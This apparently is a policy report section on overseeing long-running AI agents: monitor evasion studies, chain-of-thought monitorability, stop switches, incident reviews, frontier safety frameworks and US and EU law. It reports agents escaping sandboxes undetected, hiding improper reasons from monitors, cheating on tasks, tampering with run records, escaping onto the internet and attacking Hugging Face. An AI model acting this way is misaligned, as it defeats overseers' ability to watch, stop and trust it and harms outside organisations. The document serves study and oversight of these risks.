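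AISI first gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

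In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the runs it refused, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. A newer model, identified only by a code name, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

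The agents were instructed to escape from simulations, so these results don't show how often agents would try to escape in ordinary use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. A plan that an agent has to pursue for days will probably leave many traces in its reasoning, but a single harmful step in an otherwise harmless run may leave none.

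In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied why models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. They measured how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to their internal design. Further training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

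Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. But they conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as developers build more intelligent systems. The first finding is particularly awkward because one of the main ways developers improve their models is by making them better at predicting text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all the leading companies to publish how closely text prediction and monitorability are related in their own models.

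Even when a model must write out its reasoning, the text may not reveal what a monitor needs to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer. Suppose an agent compares two suppliers and recommends one. It may need to write out the prices to compare them but leave out an improper reason for its choice. The recommendation itself looks normal, so the monitor must rely mainly on the written reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring failed in this kind of situation.

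Developers may be able to slow the decline. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends that companies avoid training models to make their reasoning "look nice". Such training could remove signs of a problem from the reasoning without fixing the problem.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took a more active approach by rewarding models for writing reasoning that was informative about the final output, without using a monitor's verdicts in the training. Researchers had deliberately made the reasoning of three of the models harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It also improved in some models without this alteration. The results show that developers can recover some lost monitorability, but not whether the method would keep working as frontier models advance.

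Companies that buy access to a model often see less of its reasoning than its developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning, and that several of Anthropic's models omit it by default. A bank that monitors its own agents may therefore have to rely mostly on watching their actions. Mythos 5.2 got past this kind of monitoring in AISI's weakest sandbox.

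### Stopping a run

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on duty have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, so stopping is the default when people are unsure. In June, staff had done the opposite and let a test continue that later led to the Hugging Face attack.

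OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that the company has since built. The switch connects to all the work that models do on OpenAI's research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the service that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay, which occurs because the service briefly stores its permission to keep running.

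If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. This prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the switch, but a technical fault could also halt a lot of legitimate research.

Deciding to stop an agent can take far longer than 35 seconds. When the research model gained internet access in September, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A 35-second switch would have saved very little of that time unless staff had also decided to stop the job sooner.

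Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the agent has done. Programs the agent started on other computers may keep running, and stopping it halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable. An operator therefore needs a way to restore the earlier state as well as a way to stop the agent. For some jobs, the safest response may be to remove the agent's permissions first and let a person finish the step.

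### Letting an agent report that a task cannot be done

An agent can also stop on its own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But developers also train agents to be persistent. OpenAI says its earlier models returned to the user when they met a restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying.

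One proposal is to give every agent an explicit way to report that a task is impossible or that it can't finish within its limits. The report would end the run and go to a person or a separate checking program. An honest report would score better than an ordinary failure, so training would not push the agent towards cheating instead.

The scoring has to be right, or agents will give up on tasks they could do. Suppose that in training a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. Cheating passes 70% of the time, and the other 30% of the time the developer catches it and scores it −1. A report that the task is impossible scores 0.5 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If an honest attempt succeeds whenever a task is possible, the average scores are:

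| What the agent does | Task with a 90% chance of being impossible | Task with a 20% chance of being impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cheats | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reports that the task is impossible | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Under these rules, an agent scores best by reporting that a task is impossible when it probably is, and by making an honest attempt when it probably isn't. Without the penalty for cheating, cheating would average 0.7 and beat reporting in both cases. Developers would also need some tasks they know to be impossible, so they can tell true reports from false ones.

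In the earlier example from Bouke's model, the agent had a 1% chance of overstepping and a 4% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, so the eventual risk of overstepping was 20%. If an easy way to report the problem raised the chance of stopping safely to 19%, that risk would fall to 5%.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect and comes mainly from the role of unsolvable tasks in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could have learned from hundreds of reports about the same tasks that its benchmark was faulty. But a reporting option might not have stopped an agent that had already found a cheat it expected to work. Somebody would also have to read the reports. If a company ignored them, the only benefit would be that each run ended earlier.

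### Afterwards: records and review

Agents sometimes alter the evidence of what they did, as in the Hugging Face incident. According to ifeng Tech, OpenAI also reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. Their written reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

The usual protection is to store the record on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. The program around the model already handles every command, so it can send a copy of each one to that system before executing it. The record helps people find out what happened, repair the damage and check whether other agents did the same, but it doesn't prevent the first harmful action.

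Such records can be expensive to store and may collect passwords or customers' private data, which makes them a target for thieves. They also miss whatever doesn't pass through the recording program. If an agent starts a program on another computer, the record may show the command but not what the program did.

People can't read everything an agent does, so they have to choose which runs to review. If they review only the runs that a monitor flagged, they will never find the problems it misses. Reviewing a random sample of all runs can reveal those problems, but slowly. If one of 1,000 runs each day contains a problem the monitor missed, people who review 20 random runs a day have a 2% chance of finding it that day and would need 50 days on average to find the first case. Checking more of the runs that had broad permissions would shorten the wait for the most serious problems.

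Review is most useful when it leads to changes in the agent. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests and found that better results on these tests were correlated with safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training the model to remember instructions kept it within its limits for longer.

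## Which outside checks and laws apply to long-running agents?

Developers mostly decide for themselves which safeguards their agents need and when. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which link certain capabilities to certain safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks share, including commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready.

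### The capabilities that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The table compares the main triggers in the 2025 versions of three companies' frameworks, which the companies revise from time to time.

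| Developer | Cyberattacks | AI research | Escaping human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Under study, no trigger |
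| Anthropic | Under study, no formal trigger | Does all the work of a junior remote researcher or, at a higher level, fits two years of progress into one | No separate trigger |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with major attacks to add severe harm | Does all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Reasons and hides well enough that it might seriously undermine human control |

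None of these triggers depends on how long a task takes. Anthropic came closest in 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) treated software tasks of two to eight hours as an early checkpoint for autonomy. Leading models can now handle far longer tasks.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a much longer limit. Developers would halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, reached two months. The essay argues that OpenAI's research trigger would come too late, because at five times the normal pace, a seven-month wait to confirm the speed-up would allow nearly three years' worth of progress. It also objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has reached the trigger and has not defined a "generational improvement".

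One advantage of a limit on task length is that outsiders can understand it and, in principle, measure it. Two months is about eight and a half working weeks, so a model that can do one week's work is roughly three doublings away from a two-month limit. At the pace METR reported in November, that would take about 11 months, but errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could make it about four months shorter or longer.

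The rule would also have to specify which estimate counts. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the interval reached 66 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have applied to that model if the rule used the top of the interval but not if it used the central estimate. A cautious regulator would use the top, though this would also stop some models that were well short of the limit.

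A time horizon also doesn't measure what an agent tends to do or what it can access, and measuring the horizon more accurately would not fix that. An agent in a sealed sandbox and one with an employee's passwords can have the same horizon.

Triggers based on other capabilities share this weakness. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier models no higher than High for cyber capabilities, so its framework's rule on safeguards during development did not yet cover Sol when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour was closer to the "research" categories that OpenAI added in 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these include evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown.

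### OpenAI's pauses

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking skills.

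OpenAI acted before it had proof, which is sensible when the tests themselves could be dangerous. But it can still release a model rated Critical, as it later did with both Astra models, using safeguards. Competition can also loosen the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 framework let OpenAI consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

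The next pause came after the research model escaped onto the internet on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to train a replacement for the model that escaped.

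On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is especially relevant to long-running agents because it concerned what the model tended to do, which the framework's main triggers leave out.

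Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's agents also escaped from a test environment and, as TechSpot notes, hacked three organisations, which weakens the argument.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation regulators already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the Astra delay, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

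For a week-long training run, the safety argument might depend on four claims: the sandbox holds, the network blocks the internet, monitors notice an escape, and the shutdown works. If the company is 95% sure of each claim and they are independent, it should be only about 81% sure that all four are true (0.95^4). The argument could still hold if one claim were false and the other safeguards made up for it. But in September, the network block and the automatic shutdown failed in the same incident. If the company writes the claims down in advance, engineers at least know what to test.

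By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. Its policy is to halt training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal safety advisory group can examine these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, but the same advisory group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

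Other companies also rely on their own committees. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares policies from that year, Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, while Google DeepMind refers them to internal councils. The members of these bodies work for or oversee a company that loses money and time whenever they say no, however conscientious they may be.

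### The terms outsiders work under

METR has tried two kinds of outside check: a review of whole companies and an investigation of a single incident. It wants to repeat the company review periodically instead of waiting for each new release, which suits agents that developers use internally before release.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR got unusual access to four companies' models and private information, and none of them could veto the public text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. But the terms still gave the companies a lot of protection:

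- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.
- Companies could remove private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that other interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
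- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR defends these terms as concessions needed for a first attempt. Its work depends on good relationships with developers, and it stands by its conclusions. A reader commented on METR's summary that METR needs those relationships more than the companies do. That imbalance probably affects what METR leaves out more than the accuracy of what it publishes. A regulator could use the report to learn about the industry, but not to decide which company to inspect first.

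OpenAI had more control over the Hugging Face investigation. It set the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. It could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the investigators' private report had more than a hundred.

The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI then invited Wijk and colleagues back twice to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They say the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding, so the quality of the report depended on OpenAI choosing to share more than it had first agreed to.

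Critics objected that a company with so much power over the text should not get credit for an independent investigation. Some wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US air crash investigators have. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims and praise OpenAI for being forthcoming.

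The investigators' defence is reasonable for the questions they answered. The larger problem is that the agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would need to know both when deciding whether to let similar training continue.

Before the investigation at OpenAI began, METR had described a fuller one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would lead or closely review it. They would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. They might also retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether its behaviour changed. This work could take weeks or months, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had six days and spoke to nine researchers.

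### State laws in the US

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that Congress should require assessments like METR's. It objects that nearly all the AI bills then before Congress focused on testing models before public release, and that no federal framework required independent checks on agents used inside AI companies.

Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

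Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors with a legal mandate would not need a company's invitation, and the company could not quietly withdraw. How much the auditors learn will depend on whether they can examine agents the company uses internally or only check that it followed its own documents.

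California's law requires a developer's framework to cover the risk of models getting around oversight when they are used inside the company. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. An AI deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents aimed their tampering mostly at an automated scorer, so a company could plausibly argue that such an attack falls outside the definition.

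A reporting deadline also doesn't help a company notice an incident. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. TechSpot described another case in which an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, so that case might not be reportable under these laws either.

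### The European Union and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models.

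Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. On this reading, the EU could regulate how a model behaves when customers use it but not how it behaves in the developer's internal tests, even if it escaped from them.

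There are at least three replies:

- The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, so the exemption fits them less well.
- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents reached a real company's servers. This reply is weaker, because the Act's definition has planned trials in mind, not accidents.
- The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that stem from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. A company that already sells such models would have trouble arguing that its development work is irrelevant.

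No court has yet tested these arguments. The attack's timing is a further complication. When it took place in July, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce them with fines.

Legal duties and company rules can also differ in which models they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to show compliance with the new laws, depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, while the *Preparedness Framework* does not. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it could miss a model made dangerous by better training methods or by software that lets thousands of copies work together.

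### Proposals to slow down

If safeguards are falling behind, another option is to slow the development of more capable models. Leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Axios describes "pacing" as the milder word they have settled on, and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. By late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development until safeguards catch up.

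Short pauses do little to slow the growth of agents' abilities. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week delay makes them only about 9% shorter on a given date than they would have been without it. OpenAI's pauses were useful mainly because it used the time for repairs. Halving the pace of growth would have a much larger effect, because horizons would then take about 22 months instead of 11 to grow from one week to two months.

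The most common objection to slowing down is that a company doing so alone may fall behind less careful rivals. An agreement among all of them would prevent this, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. TechSpot reports that the calls for a slowdown have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Governments could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same limits on everyone, though companies in countries without such limits could continue.

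A slowdown could also delay the tools that defenders use to find flaws before attackers do, while criminals could keep using the cheap open models they already have. These points support giving defenders early access to finished models more than they support training the next one quickly, because most organisations are still struggling to install the fixes that current models have made possible.

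Any agreement would also need a way to check that companies were complying. A company can announce that it has stopped one training run while continuing to improve its methods on smaller ones. Measuring the pace of research requires internal data of the kind that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and rivals would be unlikely to slow down if they could not see that data.
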